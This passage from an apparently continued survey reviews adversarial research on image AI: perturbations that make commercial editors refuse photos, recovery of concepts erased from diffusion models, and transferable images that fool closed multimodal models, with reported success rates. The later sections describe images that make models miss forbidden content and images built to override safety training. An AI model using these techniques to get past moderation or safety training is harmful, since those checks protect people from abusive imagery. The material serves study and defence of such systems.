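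Nasery and colleagues tested the earlier protections on 148 images, computing the perturbations against an open FLUX.2 editor with a budget of 16/255. PhotoGuard's attack on the whole editor prevented a correct edit in 7.4% of cases on OpenAI's GPT-Image, 10.8% on Google's Gemini and 2.0% on xAI's Grok. The best of the earlier protections, TDAE, was designed to transfer between editors and reached at most 14.2%. These figures may be too high, because a language model judged the edits and an editor sometimes fails to follow an instruction even without interference.

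An owner could attack a closed editor by querying it directly, but this would take thousands of edits. Nasery and colleagues put the cost at more than $50 per image. At 15 to 30 seconds per edit, a thousand edits take about four to eight hours.

A perturbation meant to block editing also doesn't necessarily stop such a system from reading the photo. Nasery and colleagues cite separate 2026 work on that problem by Shao and others, who perturb private images so that open models fail to answer questions about them.

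### Making the service refuse

MIRAGE attacks the moderation system rather than the image generator. The large commercial services check an uploaded picture before editing it and refuse if it seems to break their rules, whatever the prompt. The owner therefore only has to alter a harmless photo so that this check rejects it. This is a much more familiar use of PGD, because the moderation system is essentially a classifier.

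The services keep their moderation models secret, so MIRAGE relies on transfer from eight open models. Most of them are versions of CLIP or similar models, and one is an open moderation model. For each embedding model Fᵢ, the search raises the similarity between the photo and a set T of forbidden examples:

φᵢ(x + δ) = average over y in T of cos(Fᵢ(x + δ), Fᵢ(y))

PGD maximises the sum of these scores over the models. The examples are five images and three short texts, all sexually explicit. The moderation model's score is its estimate of how unsafe the photo is. Because most of these models accept only small pictures, MIRAGE applies them to a shrunken copy of the whole photo and to random crops at full resolution. Removing the crops cut the success rate on Grok from 75% to 17% at a budget of 8/255.

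With a perturbation budget of 16/255, GPT-Image refused to edit 100.0% of the protected images, Grok 94.0% and Gemini 88.5%. Noise alone doesn't seem to explain the refusals, because when Nasery and colleagues ran Square Attack against OpenAI's public moderation service with the same budget, the editors refused at most 4.1% of the resulting images.

A smaller budget weakens the protection considerably. The following results are for 48 photos of people:

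| Budget | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 8/255 | 89.6% | 75.0% | 77.1% |
| 4/255 | 50.0% | 16.7% | 22.9% |
| 2/255 | 7.1% | 0.0% | 4.8% |

The larger budgets can leave visible marks on the photo, so owners have to choose between a good picture and reliable protection.

### Weak and strong opponents

Nasery and colleagues then let opponents process the 48 photos before uploading them. Weak opponents used only ordinary image processing, while strong ones could run open AI models on their own computers. The table gives the share of photos that the services still refused, at a budget of 16/255:

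| What the opponent did first | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, compressed or shrank the photo | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Converted it to greyscale | 89.6% | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Cropped it to a square, then changed contrast and sharpness | 73.0% | 77.0% | 75.0% |
| Purified it with an open editor | 56.2% | 64.6% | 78.0% |
| Ran PGD to undo MIRAGE | 8.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

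MIRAGE withstood JPEG compression at quality 50, which is harsher than the compression that removed most of SRIM's effect, though the two had different perturbation budgets and goals. A perturbation that has to change only one decision can apparently lose much of its strength and still work.

In the last row, the opponent reversed the owner's method, lowering the photo's similarity to explicit content on four open models. This took 2,000 steps, compared with the owner's 5,000, and removed nearly all of the protection. On GPT-Image, many of the edits were poor, and a language model judged that they no longer showed the same person. If those edits count as failures, the protection still worked for 47.9% of the photos on GPT-Image, but for only 14.6% on Gemini and 12.5% on Grok.

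An opponent can also use an open editor instead of a commercial service, and an open editor may have no moderation. Nasery and colleagues suggest adding PhotoGuard's objective to MIRAGE's, and show examples in which one perturbation stops both kinds of editor. But the owner then has to guess which open editor the opponent will use.

For now, MIRAGE could stop people who upload a photo to a well-known service and give up when it refuses. They may be a large share of the people who misuse photos, since commercial editors are the best and easiest to use. But once someone builds perturbation removal into a free app, removing the perturbation would take hardly more skill than editing the photo.

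### Who pays for a false refusal?

Nasery and colleagues argue that the companies' incentives favour the photograph's owner. A company risks lawsuits if its editor produces a harmful picture but loses little by refusing a harmless one, so it sets its filter to refuse in doubtful cases. Nasery and colleagues did not measure how these refusals affect legitimate users.

Suppose 100 people try to edit a protected photo on a service that refuses 94% of such requests, and one of them means harm. The service has a 94% chance of stopping that person, but it also refuses about 93 of the other 99. Some owners want this because they object to any edit by a stranger, and they can still edit the unprotected original themselves. The people wrongly blocked are those who have permission but only the published copy, such as a relative who wants to brighten a family photo. They are also told that they uploaded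 forbidden content.

MIRAGE could also lead social networks to delete a protected portrait or restrict its owner's account. It makes a photo resemble sexually explicit material to many models at once, and social networks may use similar models to decide which posts to remove. Nasery and colleagues tested only editing services, so nobody knows how likely this is. People could also misuse the method to make AI services refuse news photos or other pictures.

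MIRAGE relies on a flaw in moderation that companies have a strong reason to fix. If a small change can make a harmless picture look forbidden, a similar change can probably make a forbidden picture look harmless. Nasery and colleagues cite 2026 work by Zhang and others, who got past commercial systems' moderation with perturbations computed on a group of CLIP models. Fixing the flaw might end the protection that MIRAGE gives to photos already online. The services also change without notice. The success rate on Grok fluctuated significantly between early and mid-June 2026, and the published figures come from runs on 10 June.

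### One perturbation for every photograph

MIRAGE needs about 15 minutes on a graphics card for a one-megapixel picture, and SRIM about three minutes for a 17-megapixel photo. In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoid repeating the computation for each photo. They compute one universal perturbation, which even a phone could add to any photo.

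Their method targets cross-attention, which connects the prompt's words to regions of the picture. Write Aₗ(x, t) for the output of cross-attention layer l when the model edits picture x with prompt t. The perturbation minimises the average over many photos of

Σₗ ‖Aₗ(x + δ, t*) − Aₗ(x*, t*)‖₂² − Σₗ ‖Aₗ(x + δ, t) − Aₗ(x, t)‖₂²

where x* is a picture of some chosen target and t* is its name. The first sum makes the model respond to every photo as if it showed the target, and the second pushes the response away from what the photo really shows. In one example, the target is the footballer Ronaldo, and the editor treats a photo of a dog as if he were in it. Using only the first sum, Lee and colleagues could even compute a perturbation without any real photos to train on, from random noise or jumbled images.

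For classifiers, universal perturbations are usually weaker than those computed for a single image, because one pattern has to work on every image. But Lee and colleagues report that theirs matches or beats several protections computed for each photo, with a smaller perturbation budget, and that it transfers to other diffusion models. However, they computed it on the cross-attention layers of a diffusion model, and earlier protections that targeted the image generator mostly failed on closed systems that both read and edit pictures. Nasery and colleagues did not test the universal perturbation, so its effect on GPT-Image, Gemini and Grok is unknown. MIRAGE takes far longer for each photo but has worked on all three.

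A universal perturbation is also easier to remove, because an opponent who learns it can subtract it from every photo. If a public app applies it, the opponent can learn it by running a plain grey picture through the app and comparing the result with the original. Suppose the perturbation adds 8 to a pixel's red value. Subtracting 8 restores the original value exactly, unless the addition would have taken it past the maximum of 255. A value of 250, for example, becomes 255 and is restored as 247, an error of only 3. Compressing or resizing the photo would make the subtraction less exact, but the opponent could resize the perturbation in the same way.

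Computing a separate perturbation for each photo makes the protection harder to remove, but not impossible. LightShed, a 2025 method, learns a protection's typical patterns from examples and subtracts them from new pictures. Anyone who can run the protection can produce as many examples as they need.

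## Does an image model lose a concept it was trained to forget?

In concept erasure, the developer of an image generator alters the finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style or kind of content, such as the style of a painter who objects to imitations. The usual check is to ask for the concept by name and count how often it still appears. An adversarial test is a search for any input that brings the concept back.

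### Three ways to erase a concept

The first way is to retrain the weights. A widely used method, ESD ("erased stable diffusion"), trains the denoising network to make a new noise prediction ε when the prompt is the unwanted concept c:

ε(x, c) ≈ ε₀(x, ∅) − η · ( ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x, ∅) )

Here ε₀ is the original network's prediction, x is the partly denoised latent code, ∅ is an empty prompt, and η sets the strength. Suppose the original network predicts 0.2 for one value with an empty prompt and 0.5 with "church". With η = 1, the new target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. The word now steers the picture away from churches as strongly as it used to steer it towards them. Gradient ascent is a cruder method that runs ordinary training in reverse, which makes the network worse at pictures of the concept.

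A developer can also edit the cross-attention layers directly. UCE ("unified concept editing") uses a formula to compute new weights for these layers, so that they respond to the concept's name as they used to respond to something else. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out that most erasure methods redirect every concept to the same neutral target or to an empty prompt, which can damage other concepts. They instead choose a separate target for each concept they erase.

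The third way leaves the weights unchanged and steers each denoising step away from the concept. According to *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), weak steering fails to suppress the concept, while strong steering also suppresses harmless features and degrades the image. Anyone who runs an open model can also turn the steering off.

### When the name no longer works

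A model that draws something else when asked for a church may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may only avoid them when the prompt names one. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call these two cases removal and avoidance. We can't tell them apart from the picture, because a diffusion model produces a clean picture even for a meaningless string of letters.

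Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, which appeared in its final form in 2024, tested erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an attack called UnlearnDiffAtk. The attack has access to the weights and adds a few tokens to an ordinary prompt, three in the case of objects and styles. Earlier attacks needed a second generator or an outside classifier to guide the search. UnlearnDiffAtk uses the erased model's own noise predictions on an existing picture of the concept. The table shows how often ESD's models still produced the concept, with 50 prompts for each:

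| Erased concept | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 32% |
| Church | 14% | 60% |
| Parachute | 4% | 54% |
| Tench (a fish) | 2% | 36% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 24% |

The right-hand column includes the prompts that needed no attack. For parachutes, erasure had worked on 48 of the 50 prompts, and the attack defeated it on 25 of those. The figures for style depend heavily on what counts as a Van Gogh, which here means that a classifier ranks his style first among 129. If a top-three ranking is enough, the rates are 16% without the attack and 76% with it.

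ESD was the strongest of the methods in these tests. Some of the others often failed even without an attack. After UCE, for example, the model still produced images in Van Gogh's style for 62% of the ordinary prompts.

### Adversarial training for erasure

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the training method of Mądry and colleagues to concept erasure in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. The inner step of their method, AdvUnlearn, searches for text that makes the current model generate the concept again when added to the prompt. The outer step trains the model to suppress the concept for that prompt too.

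The plain combination made ordinary pictures worse. AdvUnlearn therefore adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on 243 unrelated prompts, and trains the text encoder instead of the denoising network. The table shows the effect of each change on the hardest of their erasure tasks. FID here compares generated pictures with real photographs, so lower is better:

| Version | Attack succeeds | FID |
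|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD with adversarial training | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| The same, with the penalty | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| The same, in the text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

In the denoising network, the penalty restored most of the picture quality but removed most of the added robustness. Training the text encoder instead avoided much of this trade-off, and the loss of picture quality was even smaller for easier concepts. For Van Gogh's style, the attack's success rate was 2%, down from 36% with ESD, and the FID was 17.0. For churches, the success rate was 6%, down from 60%, and the FID was 18.1.

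Training takes roughly 22 hours on one graphics card, with 1,000 rounds of about 79 seconds each. Using a one-step inner attack cuts this to less than three and a half hours, but raises the attack's success rate on the hardest task from 21% to 29%.

AdvUnlearn is much less robust when the attacker can optimise an embedding that matches no word. This attack succeeded in 28% of cases for Van Gogh's style, 36% for churches and 48% for parachutes.

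AdvUnlearn leaves the denoising network unchanged, so anyone who restores the original text encoder has the original generator. Even an attack success rate of zero would therefore not mean that AdvUnlearn had removed the concept.

### Other ways to look for the concept

Lu and colleagues added tests that don't optimise any input. In one, the original model carries out the first five of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finishes the picture. In another, they add extra random noise after every step, repeat this several times, and keep the picture that CLIP rates closest to the concept. They tested ten objects and three painting styles. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept and, in the last column, unrelated ones:

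| Method | Ordinary prompt | Embedding search | Started by original model | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction from the copy's. STEREO searches for prompts that make the model draw the concept again, then retrains the model against them.

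All five methods score about the same on ordinary prompts but differ widely on the other tests, and the most resistant methods also damage unrelated concepts the most. The ranking also depends on the test. When the original model carried out ten steps instead of five, STEREO's figure rose from 3.2% to 21.2%, while gradient ascent reached 3.2%.

A further test, in which the models filled in a masked part of a picture of the concept, is less informative because the classifier also saw the unmasked part. It recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of cases for every method, compared with 78% for the original model.

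### Language-model agents as testers

A fixed set of tests will miss some failures if different tests expose different ones. In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (July 2026), Xue, Chen and colleagues have language model agents design the tests. Their system, STACE, grounds the tests in earlier research, gives each agent a separate task, and uses the results of each round to improve the next.

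One agent proposes a test using a library of summarised papers. A second critiques the proposal's novelty, feasibility and level of detail. A third writes and runs the code, which produces ten pictures. An image classifier or a vision-language model then checks the pictures for the erased concept, and the next round uses a summary of the results. Ten rounds produce 100 pictures for each erased concept.

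The main comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten concepts, each erased with ESD. The table averages the published scores for eight of them. Ring-A-Bell is an automated prompt search from 2024:

| Tester | Three objects | Three painting styles | Two cartoon and comic characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by GPT-5 | 38.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 86.0% | 30.0% | 1.5% |
| Tests of Lu and colleagues | 84.0% | 32.0% | 11.5% |
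| STACE | 77.3% | 51.7% | 18.5% |

STACE did best on styles and characters, where the other testers found few failures, but did worse than two of them on objects. Its average over the ten concepts was 51.1%. The paper gives Ring-A-Bell's average as 45.9%, but the ten scores it lists for that method average 48.9%, so STACE's overall lead is about two points.

Xue and colleagues also measured the share of rounds with at least one success. For ESD, this was 68% at its usual strength and 39% with longer training. It was 57% for UCE and 34% for MACE, which combines edits to the attention layers with small added modules. Some of these differences come from the tester, because 27% of the proposed tests against MACE failed to run, while every test against UCE ran. Among the tests that ran, the rate for MACE is about 47%. On the larger generator SDXL with ESD, the share was 32.5%.

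The criticism stage contributed little. Without it, 63% of rounds succeeded, compared with 68% with two rounds of criticism and 62% with three.

### Aligning the text encoder and erasing locally

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, also retrain only the text encoder, but without an attack in the loop. They pair each prompt that contains the concept with a similar prompt that doesn't. A second network learns to tell the two kinds apart from the encoder's output, while the encoder learns to make that impossible. Training takes about five seconds. They justify the method with a bound:

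R(concept prompts) ≤ R(matched prompts) + D

R is the probability that the concept appears in the picture, averaged over a given collection of prompts. D is the largest difference, over a broad set of classifiers, between how often a classifier detects the concept in pictures from concept prompts and in pictures from matched prompts. If matched prompts produce the concept 1% of the time and D is 10 percentage points, concept prompts can produce it at most 11% of the time. This limit doesn't cover prompts outside the collection, which is where an attacker looks, so robustness to attack has to be tested experimentally.

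In a test on erased celebrities, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 4% of the time against TEA and 38% against GLoCE, a method that adds small modules to the denoising network and activates them only where the target appears. TEA also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where erasing Van Gogh changed pictures in his style by 0.46 on the LPIPS scale and pictures in other artists' styles by 0.26. SAFREE, which intervenes during generation, changed pictures in the other artists' styles more (0.49) than those in Van Gogh's (0.41).

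Localized methods such as GLoCE aim to limit this kind of damage. Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that they can still weaken close relatives of the target. Their own method, NLCE, dampens the target's direction in the text representation, strengthens those of related concepts, and then blanks out only the image regions where traces of the target remain. These are the results of erasing ten dog breeds at once, on a scale where the original model scores 100% in both columns:

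| Method | Erased breeds still recognised | Other breeds still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| UCE | 3.6% | 10.2% |
| GLoCE | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| NLCE | 26.8% | 91.9% |

MACE's near-perfect erasure is of little use here, because the model can hardly draw any breed. NLCE has by far the best balance between erasing the target breeds and preserving the others, but this test used ordinary prompts. When several concepts are erased, NLCE activates its edits only for those it detects in the prompt, so an adversarial test could give a very different result.

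### Did the concept survive, or did the search rebuild it?

When an adversarial search gets an erased model to generate a church, the model may have retained what it learned about churches, or the search may have assembled one from towers, arches and stained glass. The difference matters little to a painter whose style reappears, but it is very important for a claim that a model has forgotten its training pictures.

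Methods that change only the text encoder or steer the generation leave the denoising network intact, so it can still draw the concept. It is an open question whether that ability also survives methods that alter the denoising network, such as ESD and gradient ascent.

Finding an embedding that produces an erased concept is weak evidence that the concept survived in the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that the technique behind the search was designed to represent objects the model never saw in training. An embedding can also hold a lot of information. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, one embedding has 768 numbers, or about 12,000 bits in 16-bit arithmetic, while three tokens from CLIP's vocabulary carry only about 47 bits. Those 47 bits are far too few to describe a church pixel by pixel, but they can name some of its parts, so even success with a short prompt doesn't rule out that the model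 rebuilt the church from those parts.

Random noise gives more convincing evidence that the model still has the concept, because the noise contains no information about churches. When extra noise brings back a concept that ESD or UCE was used to erase, most of what appears must come from the model. Choosing the best of several pictures inflates the rate at which the concept returns, but it can't add the concept to the model. Results from the half-finished pictures are harder to interpret, since the original model may already have drawn the outline.

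The model trained with gradient ascent resisted nearly every attack, which is consistent with the target concept being gone. But it also drew only 52% of unrelated concepts recognisably, compared with 75% for UCE, so it may have lost the parts that a search could use to rebuild the target.

The cleanest control is a model trained from the start without any pictures of the concept. Suppose a search gets an erased model to produce churches in 36% of attempts. If the same search with the same effort succeeds in 30% of attempts on the control, rebuilding the concept explains most of the result. If it succeeds in only 2%, the concept had survived in the erased model. Such a control is difficult to build with a large training set, because many photographs have churches in the background, but it is feasible with a small generator and a carefully filtered set.

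An easier control is to run the search on the erased model for an object that didn't exist when its training data were collected. The success rate shows how often the search can produce something the model never learned. The tester could also search using only pictures of church exteriors, then check whether the resulting input produces convincing interiors, which those pictures don't show.

Another test is to retrain both models on pictures of churches. If the erased model needs far fewer pictures to learn the concept than the model never trained on churches, it probably retained some of the old knowledge. Farashah and colleagues leave open how well TEA would withstand such relearning.

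## Do adversarial images carry over to closed multimodal models?

Attacks on closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini rely mainly on adversarial examples that transfer from open surrogate models. Adversarial examples often transfer between classifiers trained for the same task, but it is less obvious that they also transfer to GPT or Claude, because these models answer in sentences and contain a large language model that no surrogate shares.

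### From a picture to an answer

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) studied LLaVA, an open model with a common design, in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. Its vision encoder, normally CLIP's, cuts the picture into squares and turns each square into a vector. With squares of 14 by 14 pixels, a picture of 336 by 336 pixels becomes 576 vectors. A small connecting network converts these into the kind of vectors that represent words. The language model receives them together with the user's question and writes the answer one token at a time.

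The loss adds up how unlikely the model finds each token of the correct answer:

L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, p)

Here x is the picture, p is the question and yₜ is token t of the answer. If the model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is about 0.43. The attacker can raise the loss for the correct answer or lower it for a chosen sentence. Every part of LLaVA is differentiable, so PGD works as it does on a classifier. Malik and colleagues ran Auto-PGD for 10,000 steps and got the standard LLaVA to caption photographs with sentences such as "Please Reset Your Password" in almost every attempt.

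The language model has no access to the pixels. If a perturbation moves the encoder's vectors to where a photograph of sheep would put them, the language model writes about sheep, however capable it is. LLaVA's encoder also processes the picture without using the question, so one perturbed picture can spoil the answers to many questions.

### Matching a target picture

Attacks on closed models usually leave out the language model and use only open encoders. The attacker picks a target picture xₜ and looks for a perturbation that makes the original picture resemble it:

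maximise (1/MK) · Σₘ Σₖ cos( fₘ(Aₖ(x + δ)), fₘ(Bₖ(xₜ)) )  with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

There are M encoders, fₘ is the vector that encoder m produces for a picture, and Aₖ and Bₖ are the k-th of K pairs of random crops, enlarged to the encoder's input size. In one published example, the original shows a butterfly and the target shows a man asleep among cats. The search, which doesn't use the closed model, changes the butterfly photograph slightly until several encoders each produce similar vectors for it and the photograph of the man.

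Using several encoders helps an adversarial image carry over because averaging them reduces the effect of each one's quirks. Suppose that raising a certain colour value increases the similarity by 1 through features all encoders share, while each encoder's quirks add a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. An attacker with one encoder moves the value in the right direction 69% of the time. Averaging three encoders raises this to 81%, and averaging ten raises it to 94%. Real encoders trained on similar data share some quirks, so the gain is smaller.

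Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested their method, O-Attack, on six commercial models. Its average success rate was 60.0% with one CLIP encoder and 81.4% with three. A fourth encoder raised it only to 82.2%.

Random crops keep the perturbation from depending on one view of the picture. A closed model may resize or split the picture in ways the attacker doesn't know, and a pattern that works only at one size and position would then fail. Crops were also essential to MIRAGE, the method that makes image editors refuse to edit a photograph. With O-Attack, increasing the number of crops per step from three to ten raised the average success rate from 71.7% to 81.4%, but it also raised the time per picture from about 86 to 245 seconds on one graphics card.

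Comparing random crops of the altered picture with random crops of the target also makes the match more local, because many parts of the altered picture have to resemble parts of the target. When the search compares whole pictures, a general resemblance may be enough for a high score. M-Attack, a method from 2025, used this kind of crop matching with three CLIP encoders.

### What the encoders have in common

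O-Attack uses the same three encoders as M-Attack but compares the pictures at several late layers instead of only the last. Nie and colleagues chose this approach after comparing the layers of two CLIP encoders with those of the open models LLaVA and InternVL. They counted two layers as similar if the same pictures resembled one another in both. Some layers shortly before the last matched the other model's layers better than the last one did. In a version of the attack with captions but without random changes inside the encoders, adding the late layers raised the success rate from 60.7% to 71.2%.

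The random changes come from dropout, which switches off some of an encoder's internal values at each step, and they raised the rate further, to 81.4%. O-Attack also favors agreement between the encoders by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average similarity. Similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have the same average as three similarities of 0.5, but the penalty gives the second set a higher score. This helps because a perturbation that only one encoder responds to strongly is less likely to work on a new model.

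These gains fit Ilyas and colleagues' explanation that networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. When Nie and colleagues magnified O-Attack's perturbations, they could see outlines of objects from the target picture. So at least some of what transfers is recognisable content that is too faint for people to notice in the altered photograph.

It is harder to say why closed models respond to the same content, because their developers rarely disclose which vision encoder they use. It could be a descendant of CLIP, an encoder trained on many of the same pictures, or an independent one that learned similar features. Transfer alone is not enough to determine which.

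### The encoder matters more than the language model

Malik and colleagues tested transfer in a setting where they knew every part. They built versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders but the same starting language model, computed perturbations on one version and tried them on the others. FARE is CLIP after additional adversarial training on ImageNet. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G are large encoders that had adversarial training on captioned pictures from the web and then on ImageNet. The table gives caption quality under a budget of 8/255, measured with CIDEr, a score for how closely captions match those written by people:

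| Perturbation computed on | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Perturbations computed on the CLIP version destroyed its captions but had almost no effect on the other three, even though all four had the same type of language model. If the attack had mainly exploited the language model, it should have worked on all of them. The four copies of the language model were fine-tuned separately, so they were no longer identical, but they differed far less than the results did.

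Malik and colleagues also conclude that perturbations transfer well within a family of encoders, such as CLIP and FARE or the two AdvXL models. Their figures support this only in part. Perturbations from FARE cut the CLIP version's score by 65%, but those from CLIP cut FARE's by only 3%. Perturbations from AdvXL-H cut AdvXL-G's score by 14%, but they cut the score of FARE, which is outside the family, by 18%.

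Adversarial training probably explains the lopsided result with CLIP and FARE. It made FARE insensitive to many of the fragile features that CLIP uses, so a perturbation made of those features has no effect on FARE. A perturbation that fools FARE has to change features that FARE still uses, and CLIP probably uses most of these too. This would also explain why perturbations from the AdvXL encoders did some damage everywhere.

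Other tests by Malik and colleagues also point to the encoder as the main weakness. In the prompt, they warned the standard LLaVA's language model that the picture might contain an adversarial perturbation, but this helped only marginally under a strong attack. Adding random noise to the altered picture before encoding it helped much more. It raised the cosine similarity between the vectors of the altered and original pictures from 0.53 to 0.71 and improved the captions. When they combined two vision encoders in one model, the weaker encoder limited the model's robustness.

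### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced M-Attack in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. The attack alters an image so that a model describes a different target picture. They reported success rates of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. To judge success, they had a language model compare descriptions and also counted how many of the target's keywords appeared in the answer.

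The success rate varied widely between models and these measures. In one comparison of surrogate groups, the attack succeeded on GPT-4o for 85% of pictures and on Gemini 2.0 for 76%, but on Claude 3.5 for at most 17%. 70% of GPT-4o's answers passed the loosest of three keyword counts and only 14% passed the strictest, so GPT-4o often mentioned something from the target without describing it fully.

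Nie and colleagues ran M-Attack again on newer models, alongside O-Attack. They took 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and paired them with 1,000 target pictures. Each closed model described the altered picture and the target, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.5 counted as success. These are the results for six commercial models, two of which (Qwen and Kimi) have public weights that the attacks did not use:

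| Model | M-Attack, 8/255 | O-Attack, 8/255 | M-Attack, 16/255 | O-Attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 52% | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 40% | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21% | 53% | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19% | 57% | 37.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 11% | 59% | 40.9% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 25% | 49.5% | 79.7% |

The figures for 8/255 are all whole percentages, which suggests a smaller sample of about 100 pictures, so differences of a few points there mean little. The version of Grok is also uncertain because the paper's list of models includes Grok 4.1 Fast instead of Grok 4.3.

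M-Attack's fall from over 90% on GPT-4o to 29.1% on GPT-5.4 is not clear evidence of progress in robustness, because the two tests differ in more than the model, and a success rate also depends on the pictures, the judge and the cut-off. The 2026 test does allow a direct comparison between M-Attack and O-Attack, since both used the same surrogates, budget, pictures and judge. O-Attack's 77.2% on GPT-5.4 shows that most of M-Attack's failures were due to the attack. A tester who had run only M-Attack would have greatly overestimated GPT-5.4's robustness, just as weak attacks once made classifier defences look strong.

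A successful attack here does not necessarily make the model describe only the target. The judge's instructions reserve ratings between 0.5 and 0.7 for descriptions with the same subject but a different perspective or missing details, and O-Attack averaged 0.648 across ten commercial models. Many of the success rates fell close to zero as the cut-off approached 0.9.

One example turns a motorboat into sheep in a field. GPT-5.4 described three sheep looking out of a trailer, and Claude described them in a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. In other examples, some models reported that the image looked wrong. Gemini called one picture a "surreal, composite image", and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 called another distorted and glitched. Seed 2.0 was also the hardest to fool of the 24 models in the study, with an attack success rate of 49.2%.

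The cut-off of 0.5 still separates the target from unrelated scenes fairly well. Two older attacks in the same test, AnyAttack and COA, succeeded on an average of only 2.1% and 0.6% of pictures across the ten commercial models. These rates would be higher if the judge often accepted unrelated descriptions.

### Questions, reasoning and moderation

Nie and colleagues also asked the six models questions about 300 altered photographs. Average accuracy was 60.7% on the originals, 29.3% after M-Attack and 16.1% after O-Attack. Any wrong answer lowers accuracy, even one unrelated to the target, so these results are not comparable with the success rates for descriptions. The search never used these questions, so the lower accuracy shows that the attacks' effect isn't limited to one prompt.

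More reasoning did not reliably help. O-Attack succeeded on 64% of pictures when GPT-5.5 answered directly and on 70% when it reasoned at length. The six-point difference may be chance, but reasoning did not bring the large improvement one would expect if the model could work out what the picture really showed. Reasoning can't recover details that the encoder has lost, though it can reveal a contradiction in what the encoder passes on.

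Image moderation is a more practical test, in which the models had to say whether pictures contained a certain kind of forbidden content, such as violence. O-Attack lowered the share of forbidden pictures that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. MIRAGE does the reverse. These results are for models asked to act as moderators, though, and a company's own service may combine several checks.

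These results apply only to the model versions tested, and Nie and colleagues warn against extending them to other versions in the same family. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were not their developers' largest.

### Images that did not transfer

Schaeffer and others (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, searched for images that would override models' safety training. The images they found worked on the open models used in the search but almost never on others. Transfer was no better between models with the same vision encoder. Images transferred partially only between nearly identical models, such as one model at two stages of training.

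The difference in goals may explain much of this. Every model that describes pictures has to connect pictures of sheep with the word "sheep". An attacker who wants a closed model to mention sheep can use this shared connection, and only has to change the picture so that the encoder represents it as sheep. But no ordinary picture makes a model answer in a particular manner whatever the question. The search therefore has to find vectors that, passed through one connecting network, happen to make one language model answer that way. There is no reason to expect the same vectors to have the same effect on another model.

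The surrogates differed as well. Schaeffer and others computed their images on complete vision-language models, so the gradient passed through the language model and the connecting network and depended on the peculiarities of both. Nie and colleagues used only encoders, with crops and dropout to make the perturbation less specific to them. Malik and colleagues also used complete models, without such measures, and most of their perturbations transferred poorly even though they only had to spoil a caption. Transfer therefore depends on how the attacker computes the perturbation as well as on how easy the goal is.

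One could separate the two explanations by keeping O-Attack's encoders and crops and changing only the goal. That is difficult because an encoder alone doesn't produce answers to measure. The failures are good evidence that the images of Schaeffer and others don't transfer, but weaker evidence that no image can. AnyAttack's 2.1% would also have suggested that commercial models were safe from false descriptions, but O-Attack averaged 77.1% on the same ten models.

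### One perturbation for many photographs

An attacker with thousands of photographs might prefer one universal perturbation, like the one that Lee and colleagues computed against image editors. The search then maximises the average similarity over a collection of photographs x₁ to xₙ:

maximise (1/n) · Σᵢ cos( f(xᵢ + δ), f(xₜ) )  with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

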